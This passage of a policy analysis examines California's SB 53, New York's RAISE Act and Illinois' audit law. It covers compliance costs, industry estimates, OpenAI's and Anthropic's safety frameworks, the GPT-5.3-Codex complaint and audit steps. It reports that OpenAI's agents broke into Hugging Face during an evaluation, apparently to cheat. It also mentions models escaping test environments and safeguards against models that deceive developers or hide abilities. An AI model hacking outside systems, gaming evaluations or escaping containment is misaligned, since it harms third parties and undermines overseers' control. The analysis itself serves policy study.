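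In Illinois, the yearly audit means that developers cannot rely entirely on their own account of whether they kept their promises.

### The problem of weak promises

Critics of disclosure can fairly object that a developer can comply by promising very little. The penalties may even encourage this. A promise to use "appropriate methods" is much harder to break than a promise to run a particular test before every release, so a cautious lawyer would advise Calder to choose the vaguer wording.

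Supporters reply that the public can at least see a weak promise. The ten topics prevent a developer from quietly omitting a subject such as the security of its model weights. Bommasani and colleagues argued that once developers have to disclose their safety practices and outsiders can verify them, a company that falls behind will attract scrutiny, which they expected to produce a "race to the top". Journalists could compare Calder's framework with a rival's and ask why Calder's threshold is higher. Business customers could ask the same before signing a contract, and legislators could model future requirements on the best frameworks.

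This would work better for some companies than for others. A developer that sells to hospitals and banks has a reputation for caution to protect, so it has much more to lose from an unflattering comparison than one whose customers care mainly about price and performance. Comparison is also difficult if companies use different tests and describe them vaguely. The Assembly committee noted that existing model cards varied so much in detail that they could make some models falsely appear safer than others, and SB 53 does little to standardise the cards.

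The working group recognised the danger of what some scholars call "transparency washing", in which governments and companies pursue disclosure without changing anything of substance. It said reports should be public, follow clear standards, and feed into a definite plan for using the information. SB 53 makes most of the reports public but provides no detailed standard for them. Legislators should have kept the earlier wording, which required testing procedures "in specific detail", because it would have made it harder for developers to comply with vague promises.

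Still, the objection does not show that disclosure is useless. Before SB 53, California had no law aimed specifically at developers that published an ambitious safety policy and then ignored it. Now a large developer that violates its published framework risks a penalty. That risk makes developers more likely to keep the promises they publish, though it may not lead them to promise more.

### Trade secrets and dangerous details

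The opposite objection is that developers will have to reveal too much. A rival might learn how Calder trains and tests its models, and a criminal might learn which safeguards are weak or which biological tasks the models perform best.

Bommasani and colleagues thought the industry was still so secretive that it could disclose much more with little or no burden. A company loses almost nothing by publishing what its competitors already know, and it spends little on publishing information it already produces for its own use. They proposed giving commercially sensitive information only to the government, if the government could keep it safe. For security flaws, they recommended the usual practice in computer security, where researchers warn the people who can fix a flaw before publishing it.

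The companies' conduct supports this answer. Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic all published safety frameworks before the law required them to, and they continued to compete fiercely. Anthropic claimed that sharing its safety research and explaining its release decisions strengthened its work. That claim suited its campaign for the bill, but a company that was losing secrets through disclosure would be unlikely to ask for more of it.

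The objection is stronger for the details of dangerous tests. Evidence such as the exact tasks and the model's answers would best allow outside biologists to check Calder's work, but it may also be the most useful to an attacker. Calder would be right to redact it. The public would then have to take Calder's summary largely on trust, unless an outside evaluator or a government agency had seen the full results. The redaction rule addresses most of the worry about secrets, but it makes independent checking more important.

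### OpenAI and "reverse federalism"

OpenAI at first wanted the federal government to stop states from regulating AI developers. In March 2025 it asked the Trump administration to preempt state laws that risked "bogging down innovation" (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides*, 2025). Fortune (2025) described the company's alternative as a voluntary framework that would set no rules and give developers a single "front door" to the federal government. Hundreds of AI bills were then pending in the states, and the industry feared having to comply with many conflicting laws.

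By August 2025 OpenAI was urging Newsom to harmonise state rules with emerging international standards such as the EU's AI Act, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants California to Take the Lead in Setting a National Standard* (2025). But it lobbied against SB 53 that year. By the following spring it was promoting similar laws in state after state and supporting the Illinois bill. Gizmodo, citing Politico, attributed this strategy and its name, "reverse federalism", to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer.

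In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, published on OpenAI's website in July 2026, Lehane (2026) set out the idea of reverse federalism. In ordinary federal lawmaking, Congress sets a national rule and the states follow it. Under reverse federalism, states pass laws that mirror one another until developers face what is in effect a national standard, which Congress can then adopt. Lehane named three essential elements: a safety framework with published risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He credited California with the disclosure rules, New York with showing that another state could adopt them, and Illinois with adding verification.

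This was a limited change. OpenAI still preferred a national framework and warned against a "patchwork" of state laws. Lehane wanted the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced models, and argued that states should not conduct highly technical reviews or manage major national security risks. But OpenAI now treated matching state laws as a step towards a national standard, and could accept SB 53's duties as long as other states did not add many of their own.

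The states are also less aligned than Lehane suggested. Only Illinois requires audits, which he counted among the core elements that California, New York and Illinois had agreed on. A developer might extend the Illinois audit to its work everywhere, which would give the other states some of the benefit, but the attorneys general of California and New York still could not penalise a company for refusing an audit.

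In August 2026, a month after disclosing the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI went further and asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the company wanted the law to require monitoring of new models during development and stronger cybersecurity throughout. Forkast reported that OpenAI also backed other California bills, including one on biological threats.

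The request may have been sincere, but it would also have suited OpenAI commercially. An expert told Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter rules might protect the company's lead, because OpenAI could absorb costs that smaller competitors could not. The request also seems at odds with Lehane's warning five weeks earlier against "policy creep" in state laws, since those laws will diverge if California adds duties and other states do not follow.

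The proposal also goes beyond disclosure. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they manage the risks of internal use, while OpenAI's version would require developers to monitor their models during training and testing. That monitoring would be a binding safety duty that starts before release, like some of the duties in SB 1047.

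## The case against state rules for model developers

Many opponents of state rules object to both disclosure duties and binding ones because they think a state is the wrong body to impose them. They include trade associations, investors in AI start-ups and the White House. President Trump has called for "a single federal standard, not 50 different states regulating", in remarks that Crenshaw and Richards (2025) quoted for the US Chamber of Commerce. In March 2026 his administration asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Some computer scientists instead question whether rules on models can prevent misuse at all.

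### The cost of differing rules

The most common complaint is about cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, expects that developers will have to build different features for different states and meet some contradictory requirements. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) describes three ways this would slow the spread of AI. Vendors would spend their time on state-specific features and contracts, each state would become a separate, smaller market, and the risk of a lawsuit in one state could keep a whole category of products out of that state. Start-ups have a similar worry, since a company with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of obligations, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026).

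CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025 and 131 that became law. Its figures come from a list last updated on 10 July 2025, before any governor had signed SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315, so the 131 laws include none of these three.

Frontier developers face much less of a patchwork. Morrison Foerster found that California and New York require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports. Legislators in different states also coordinated their work, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). *AI Regulation Is Coming to Your State*, from the free-market research group FREOPP, objects that California, Texas and Colorado did not consult one another and that "none of them are using the same definitions", which may be true of AI laws in general but not of the frontier laws.

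Some differences remain between the three laws. New York makes large developers file a disclosure statement every two years, naming their main owners, and pay a share of the programme's running costs. A developer that fails to file can be liable for $1,000 a day. The Illinois audit will probably cost more than any of this. Still, a developer can comply with all three laws by meeting the strictest version of each duty, for example by reporting every incident within 72 hours. New York could use its rulemaking power to increase these differences, although its office can also accept equivalent federal rules on incident reports in place of the state's.

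Nobody appears to have published an independent economic study of what the three laws cost developers. In *The Evidence Gap*, a paper for the venture capital firm a16z, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) complain that judges almost never have the data to weigh the costs and benefits of a state law. Legislators usually lack that data too.

The closest thing to an estimate of the work involved comes from Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank generally sceptical of regulation. In *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked several chatbots to read an early version of the RAISE Act and estimate how long compliance would take. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. By his account, that version still included outside audits and the ban on unreasonably risky releases, both of which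 New York later dropped.

These hours are cheap for a company of this size. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) cites a wage of $100.61 an hour for lawyers, from a study that California commissioned. At that rate, 2,810 hours would cost about $283,000, or less than 0.06% of the $500 million revenue threshold for a "large" developer. At $395 an hour, the market rate Rinehart gives for some contract engineers, the total would be $1.1 million, or about 0.2%.

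A chatbot's guess is weak evidence, and official estimates may not be much better. When the Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule for frontier developers under President Biden, it expected the work to take 5,000 hours a year across up to 15 companies. CCIA, the Chamber of Commerce and TechNet told the department this was far too low. But the true figure for the RAISE Act could be several times the chatbots' highest guess and still matter little to a large developer.

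Safety measures also cost more than the paperwork. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI strengthened its security and said the work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. SB 53 requires such measures only if a developer promises them in its framework. A law that made them compulsory would cost developers much more than SB 53 does.

Much larger figures have been cited, but they concern other laws. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites an estimate that complying with the EU's AI Act could account for up to 17% of the cost of an AI system. Crenshaw and Richards warned of up to 713,000 lost jobs and $53.7 billion in lost output by 2030. They extrapolated those figures to the whole country from a projection for Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which regulates how businesses use AI.

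### CCIA's $600 billion estimate

The best-known figure in this debate comes from CCIA, which claims that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion between 2026 and 2035. CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, reached the total by adding two amounts.

The smaller amount is $39 billion saved on government contracts. Wagener expected the government to spend $1.3 trillion on professional services over the decade. CCIA's own research had found that AI makes workers who use it 15% more productive, and he assumed that uniform rules would raise adoption by 20%. Multiplying the two percentages gave him a saving of 3%.

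The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Wagener started with a projection from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035, or about $660 billion that year. He assumed that the gain would grow linearly from 2026 and that the Treasury would collect 17.3% of it each year.

He credited the entire gain to preemption, which is right only if AI would add nothing to GDP for ten years while states kept their laws. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), the source of the 1.5%, compared an economy that has AI with one that does not. It did not estimate how much of the difference would disappear under state regulation. CCIA itself claims only that state laws would delay "most" of the domestic benefits beyond the ten years, and it offers no measurement to support this.

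The two halves of the estimate also use inconsistent assumptions. The half on government contracts assumes that preemption raises the use of AI by 20%. If Wagener had likewise counted only a fifth of the GDP gain when estimating taxes, the extra revenue would have been about $112 billion. If state laws reduced the gain by 1%, preemption would bring in less than $6 billion.

The straight line also makes the revenue arrive earlier. Arnon expected AI to have almost no effect on productivity at first and its largest effect in the early 2030s. In what he called a very preliminary analysis, he estimated that AI as a whole could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion over the same ten years. Deficits depend on spending as well as taxes, so this figure is not strictly comparable with the revenue estimate for repealing state laws, but it is odd that the estimate for repeal is larger.

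CCIA describes its figure as cautious because Penn Wharton's projection was the lowest of the four it considered. That would make it a cautious estimate of the benefits of AI, not of preemption. Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) had put the saving at up to $269 billion, using a Goldman Sachs growth projection. The newer total is more than double that, mainly because Wagener changed his growth assumptions.

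Lawmakers should not rely on this estimate. It also covers every state law that singles out AI, so it could not show what the three frontier laws cost even if the arithmetic were sound.

### One large state legislating for the country

Crenshaw and Richards argue that companies operating nationwide are "effectively bound by the most restrictive state laws", wherever they are based. The policy analyst Adam Thierer has predicted that California and New York will shape national AI policy. *Debunking The Deregulators*, which Winters and Weiland (2025) wrote for the Consumer Federation of America, quotes him to dispute the idea that big Democratic states would dominate.

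Thierer was largely right about the frontier laws, as OpenAI's single governance framework for all three states suggests. But this undercuts the complaint about cost, because if the strictest state sets the rule for everyone, a developer has one rule to follow instead of fifty.

The White House objects to the content of the state laws as well as their reach. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden 2026), a brief for the conservative Institute for Family Studies, reports that the White House has named the RAISE Act among the "woke" state laws that Congress should override. The label does not fit, because the act deals with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

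A better objection is that state rules weaken democratic accountability. Texans cannot vote out California's legislators, yet California's law affects the models Texans use. This matters less while the main duty is to publish information, since Texans can read a safety framework as easily as Californians can. The objection would be stronger if one state could stop a release, because the whole country might then go without the model.

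State legislators reply that Congress is free to pass its own law. Senator Wiener told The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* that Congress normally overrides state law when it passes a comprehensive scheme, and that people could then argue about its contents. *How California just got AI regulation all wrong*, by the American Innovators Network, a coalition that campaigns for start-ups, warns that early state laws often complicate and delay national ones. In this case the state laws seem to have helped, because CSIS found that drafters of a possible federal bill were using the laws' core elements as a model.

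### What state officials know

By March 2026, legislators in 44 states and Washington, DC had introduced more than 800 AI bills that year. Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) objected that legislators had had little chance to study the costs and benefits or find out whether the market was failing.

States' lack of expertise is most serious for weapons risks. To judge whether a model gives real help with a nuclear or biological weapon, a state official may need classified information that only the federal government holds. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat a developer as complying with state requirements if it had a safety agreement with a federal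 agency such as CAISI, or had signed a parallel framework such as the EU's code of practice.

This is a good argument against having states design weapons tests or license models. It is a much weaker argument against the laws states have passed, because those laws have developers run the tests themselves. States still need officials who can recognise a misleading summary of the results, and they may have trouble hiring them.

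CAISI's tests are also a poor substitute for the state duties, because companies take part voluntarily and an agreement with a federal agency need not require them to publish anything. A state could reasonably accept CAISI's results as evidence of good testing and still require the developer to publish its framework.

### Regulating uses instead of models

Some critics would regulate how people use AI, not how developers build models. a16z's *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* argues that laws aimed only at model development do nothing to strengthen consumer protection. On this view, fraud is illegal whether or not the fraudster used a chatbot, and governments should focus on catching fraudsters.

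The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the technical argument that people could still use a model maliciously even if developers could make it safe in itself. A model that helps write a polite email to a colleague can also help write a fraudulent one, and the fraud may not be evident from the text. Rinehart, who quotes them, adds that the main obstacle to making a weapon is access to dangerous materials. He points out that leading companies now rely on filters and monitoring outside the model to catch misuse.

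Punishing the offender works well for ordinary crimes, where the police can find the offender and a court can compensate the victim, but it comes too late for an attack that kills thousands of people. Controls on dangerous materials would help, and states could have them alongside rules for developers. The developer is mostly responsible for running the filters that Rinehart describes. SB 53 requires a developer to describe all its safeguards against catastrophic risk, including those outside the model, so his point is hardly a reason to exempt developers.

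Rules about how customers use a model don't cover harm that happens when no customer is involved. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, apparently to find information that would help them cheat.

Assembly Member Bores defended the RAISE Act by saying that it dealt only with a small set of very severe risks and would ensure that "no company has an economic incentive to cut corners". A law regulating how models are used cannot easily remove that incentive, because it applies after the developer has decided how much to spend on testing.

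Regulating uses can also cost far more than regulating developers. California's study of its rules on automated decisions and privacy risk assessments considered up to 52,326 businesses, and estimated that those two sets of rules would cost more than $1 billion in the first year. Only a handful of companies train frontier models. The comparison does not refute a16z's proposal, because a16z would rather enforce existing consumer law than add rules on that scale. But trade associations cannot fairly cite the cost of Colorado's law on uses as a reason to stop states from regulating developers.

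### Whether the rules protect the largest companies

Investors in start-ups suspect that large laboratories support regulation because it holds back their rivals. According to a16z's *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership*, a patchwork of state laws may burden the big platforms but can "cripple Little Tech", because a small firm has to take engineers off its product to deal with each new law. OpenAI agreed about the costs in its letter to Newsom: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

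The big companies had some influence on the rules. Wiener wrote to Google, Meta and OpenAI in July 2025 to ask for their views on SB 53, according to Project Liberty's *The AI safety law that Big Tech supported* (2025). CSIS found that the state proposals that became law were the modest ones that mirrored what the industry already did.

But the laws exempt most of the firms that a16z is worried about. A start-up that builds an app on someone else's model has no duties under any of the three laws, and neither does the coffee shop owner whom Crenshaw and Richards imagine giving up on AI because of state rules. A start-up that trains a frontier model has only the basic duties while its revenue stays below the threshold.

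A company that grows past $500 million in annual revenue takes on the full set of duties the following year, while its older rivals already have the staff and the documents. If compliance takes about as many hours as Rinehart's chatbots estimated, this is a small handicap for a firm that can afford to train a frontier model. The yearly audit in Illinois may be a larger handicap, and the monitoring and security rules that OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to adopt could be larger still. The suspicion about incumbents is therefore a weak objection to SB 53 as enacted, but legislators should take it seriously when a leading laboratory asks them to add to the law.

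## Whether disclosure leads to better testing before release

Supporters of SB 53 expected developers to test more carefully once they had to publish their plans and results. It is hard to tell whether this has happened, because the leading developers were already publishing much of this material before the law took effect. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it wrote that the requirements would formalise practices that it and many of its competitors already followed.

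A new document is therefore weak evidence that a developer has run a new test. Better evidence would be a test run, or a release delayed, because of the law. There seems to be no clear public example of either. In February 2026 Senator Wiener himself thought it was too soon to judge whether SB 53 was working, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

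### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to publish a plan for complying with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The plan, the Frontier Compliance Framework, covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. Anthropic said that much of it came from practices the company had followed for years. It kept its older safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as a separate, voluntary document.

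OpenAI (2026) made a similar division on 28 May 2026, when it published a Frontier Governance Framework for its legal obligations and kept its older Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond them.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts dangerous capabilities into three tiers. For cyberattacks, a second-tier model could automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, giving a small group substantial new abilities. A third-tier model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. These descriptions give readers a good idea of OpenAI's concerns.

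It is much harder to learn how OpenAI assigns a model to a tier. Before release, the company runs tests and compares the results with scores it chose in advance. But it does not name the tests or give the scores in the framework, and it makes the final decision by a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. An outside biologist or security researcher could not repeat the assessment from this description.

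The table compares OpenAI's framework with version 3.0 of Anthropic's voluntary policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February 2026.

| Subject | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | Meaningful help to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree |
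| New kinds of weapon | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the full production cycle of a biological threat without human help | Significant help to groups such as expert-backed teams, with potential damage far beyond that of COVID-19 |
| Outside experts | OpenAI "may" ask for their input | Must review the company's risk reports in certain circumstances |
| Risk that is too high | No release until further safeguards reduce the risk to "acceptable levels" | Anthropic follows its own plan, and recommends stricter measures that it does not promise to take alone |

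OpenAI and Anthropic describe their thresholds for known weapons in similar terms but could reach different conclusions about the same model. OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, so the baseline does not rise as chatbots improve. Anthropic gives no baseline in its threshold.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect. In its release report, *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, OpenAI said it was treating the model as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the first time it had done so for any model. It admitted that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold. It also treated the model as High in biology, but concluded that it was not High in AI self-improvement. The report was cautious and fairly candid, but OpenAI had been publishing system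 cards long before the law required them.

Anthropic has promised more than the law requires in some respects. Under its voluntary policy, it publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report must explain how the models' abilities, the likely threats and the company's safeguards fit together, and assess the overall risk. But Anthropic's February models did not yet meet the conditions for compulsory outside review, so the company was only running trials of the review process.

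### How firm the promises are

The most detailed comparison of safety frameworks is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the research group SaferAI. It scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives a quotation, a score and the reasoning behind the score for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion.

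The scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best competitor on each criterion would have scored 54%, so developers could promise much more than they do without inventing new practices.

| Area | Median score | Score with every competitor's best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
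| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap was largest for governance, where companies can borrow established practices from other industries. Most of the twelve companies did not commit to putting a senior executive in charge of risk, and seven scored zero on internal audit. The working group behind SB 53 argued that the science of testing was immature, which may explain why companies analyse risk poorly but not why they fail to promise an internal auditor.

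All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. They often relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how anyone would measure them. OpenAI's 2026 framework likewise does not say how likely a catastrophe would have to be before the risk became unacceptable. Companies also used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Several measured their risk relative to their competitors', which would allow all companies to lower their standards together if every company did it.

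These scores measure what companies promised, and a company might behave better or worse than its document suggests. Stelling and colleagues acknowledged that some scores involved subjective judgement and that low scores may be natural in such a young field. No comparable study appears to have examined whether companies keep their promises, and vague promises would make such a study difficult.

The study appeared in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, so it would make a good baseline. If researchers repeated it in 2027 and the median had risen well above 18%, that would be some evidence that disclosure leads to firmer promises, but it wouldn't show that those promises led to better tests.

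Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) assessed the statute against ten principles of AI governance, including safety and accountability, and found only partial or vague alignment. It judged the law's design within days of the law taking effect, so it cannot establish how developers will respond.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

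The first serious accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required. If the claim is true, OpenAI broke the law, which requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks.

OpenAI had applied some safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had promised not to release a High-risk model without them. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and used automated monitors to divert suspicious traffic to GPT-5.2, which is weaker at hacking. These measures protect mainly against people who misuse the model, but The Midas Project's complaint concerned misalignment safeguards, which protect against a model that deceives its developer,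 sabotages safety research or hides its abilities.

Nolan (2026) reported OpenAI's response in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The company said that a High cybersecurity rating triggered the extra safeguards only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. It also called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had used the system card to clarify the intended meaning.

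Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. That criticism is fair because OpenAI wrote the rule and could have amended it at any time.

OpenAI's claim about autonomy is hard for outsiders to check. The company said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI had responded to doubt about the model's hacking abilities by assuming the worst and adding safeguards, but it did not do the same when in doubt about autonomy.

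The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. The accusation is unproven and may have been wrong. Still, the dispute shows one way disclosure can work. Outsiders compared a promise with a release report, found an apparent mismatch within days, and made the company explain itself in public.

The dispute also gave every developer a reason to promise less. Three months later, OpenAI published a framework that commits it to "appropriate" safeguards without tying particular safeguards to any tier. There is no evidence that the complaint caused this, and the Preparedness Framework remains in use. But OpenAI has designated the newer document as its framework under SB 53, so a group bringing the same kind of complaint today would have fewer specific commitments to cite.

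A similar dispute arose in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger safeguards before the company continues developing a model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Calvin and Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, both thought that a model OpenAI was using internally had already reached that level, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). OpenAI did not classify any model as Critical until September. A specific promise like this one offers limited protection if the developer alone decides when its conditions are met.

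### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 shows what SB 53 allows when a company weakens its plan. Its original 2023 policy was based on conditional promises. For example, if a model became capable enough to help with a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards. The company promised to keep the risk from its models at an acceptable level regardless of what competitors did. In effect, it was pledging to pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

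In version 3.0, Anthropic replaced that pledge with two lists. The first contains measures it plans to take whatever other companies do. The second contains stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry but does not promise to follow alone. It has, however, made some commitments that apply if it can be confident that competitors are doing the same. Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are not "hard commitments".

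Anthropic mainly argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The company admitted that this situation had not yet arisen. It concluded that the best solution was probably for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers.

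Anthropic (2026) also gave a scientific reason, which was that its thresholds had turned out to be much less clear than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biological tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.

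SB 53 did little to restrict this change. Anthropic treats the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, so by the company's reading, the law's rules on changing a framework did not apply. Even if the pledge had been in the compliance framework, Anthropic could have dropped it by publishing the new version and explaining the change. In either case, the law would forbid Anthropic to mislead the public about how it manages catastrophic risk, including by claiming to have a pledge it had abandoned.

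Two months before the change, Anthropic had praised SB 53 for ensuring that developers could not "quietly" abandon their commitments. The claim was accurate, but SB 53 could have guaranteed only that the public would learn that the pledge had been dropped. Anthropic announced its new policy openly and explained its reasons at length, as it had with earlier versions. Policies of this kind also change often. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), an entry in an archive of company policies, records a later version dated 14 August 2026.

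Yet Anthropic's experience is also the best available evidence that a published commitment can improve safety. The company reported that it developed better filters for blocking dangerous biological and chemical content because it needed them to comply with its policy. It put the stricter safeguards into effect in May 2025. It also said the policy had encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. This is a company's account of its own success, so it deserves some caution, although the filters do exist and Anthropic was equally open about what had failed.

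The commitment that produced those filters was specific and demanding, and no state required it. A company that fears a penalty under SB 53 can put such promises in a voluntary document, or stop making them. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring developers to name their tests in every framework and state what they will do at each threshold, but would have to accept that developers will sometimes need to revise both.

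### A comparison with toxic-release reporting

The United States has decades of experience with another disclosure law, the Toxics Release Inventory. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Factories above a certain size must report every year how much of each listed chemical they release into the air, water and land, and the government publishes the figures.

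Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half in about a decade, although the law does not order any factory to cut its pollution. Disclosure probably explains some of the fall, because it showed managers, investors and neighbours which plants were the worst. It can't explain all of it, because other environmental rules became stricter over the same period. Factories also often estimated their own figures, so some of the reported fall may not have been real.

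The comparison is encouraging for SB 53 in one respect. Companies that know more about a danger than the public does may act on it once they have to publish what they know, even if nobody orders them to act.

But the inventory's figures are easier to compare than disclosures under SB 53. A pound of benzene is the same at every factory, so a journalist can quickly rank a hundred plants. The risk from an AI model has no such unit, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can easily show how a test score relates to the chance of a disaster. Factories also release chemicals every day, which gives the public a record of actual pollution, while the catastrophes covered by state AI laws may never happen.

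Disclosure can also make a careful AI developer look worse than a careless one, unless the law sets a minimum standard for testing. A developer that looks hard for dangerous abilities will have more bad news to publish than one that runs a few easy tests.

### Proposals to strengthen the law

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice. Ziosi and twelve co-authors, led by Scott Singer, repeated the California working group's case for disclosure as a way to gather evidence for later policies. They called the law "a critical first step" that should not be the last, and they expected government bodies to check developers' claims.

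Ziosi and her co-authors wanted California to strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that could automate AI research. They also listed basic questions the state must settle as it implements SB 53, including how detailed the frameworks should be. More than a year after Newsom signed the law, developers still had no clear answer to that question.

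The report is a sympathetic account by people close to the policy. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the original working group, helped write the report and has since joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on it, has moved to OpenAI. Both finished their work on the report before these moves, and their closeness to the subject gives them useful knowledge, but the report is not an independent evaluation of SB 53.

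Eight days later, Newsom went further and released recommendations from a group of experts that included Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reported that the group wanted the state, rather than the companies, to set baseline safety standards. The group also wanted to require developers to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and to let the state order a company to shut down a model in an emergency.

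These are only proposals, but they are a major change for a governor who vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed a disclosure law in its place. They followed dozens of incidents in which models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems.

A baseline standard would make developers' results easier to compare and stop a company from meeting its legal duties with a few easy tests. The state would still face the same problem as Anthropic, which could not tell, after more than two years of work, whether its own models had crossed its biological threshold. California could begin with rules that do not depend on knowing exactly where the danger starts, such as requiring developers to run a common set of tests, publish the scores and give outside evaluators enough time and access to check them.

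## Whether outside audits can check compliance

Outsiders can compare a developer's published promises with its published reports, as The Midas Project did with GPT-5.3-Codex, but they cannot see the company's internal records, as an auditor can. Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an auditor every year starting in 2028, and California has passed two laws about the auditors.

### The Illinois audit step by step

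The audit duty in SB 315 applies from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Size depends on the previous calendar year's revenue, so a frontier developer that first passes $500 million in 2028 would qualify on 1 January 2029 and have until 1 April. Under the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, each audit involves the following steps:

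1. The developer chooses an auditor with "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or hiring experts in the safety of frontier models. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other.
2. The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results.
3. The auditor examines all the materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. To protect secrets, the developer may make the auditor read them on its premises, restrict notes and copies, and impose confidentiality.
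4. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes and explains any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls in detail. The report must also name the people involved, disclose their conflicts of interest, and explain the methods and the kinds of information they reviewed. The lead auditor signs it to certify the results.
5. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

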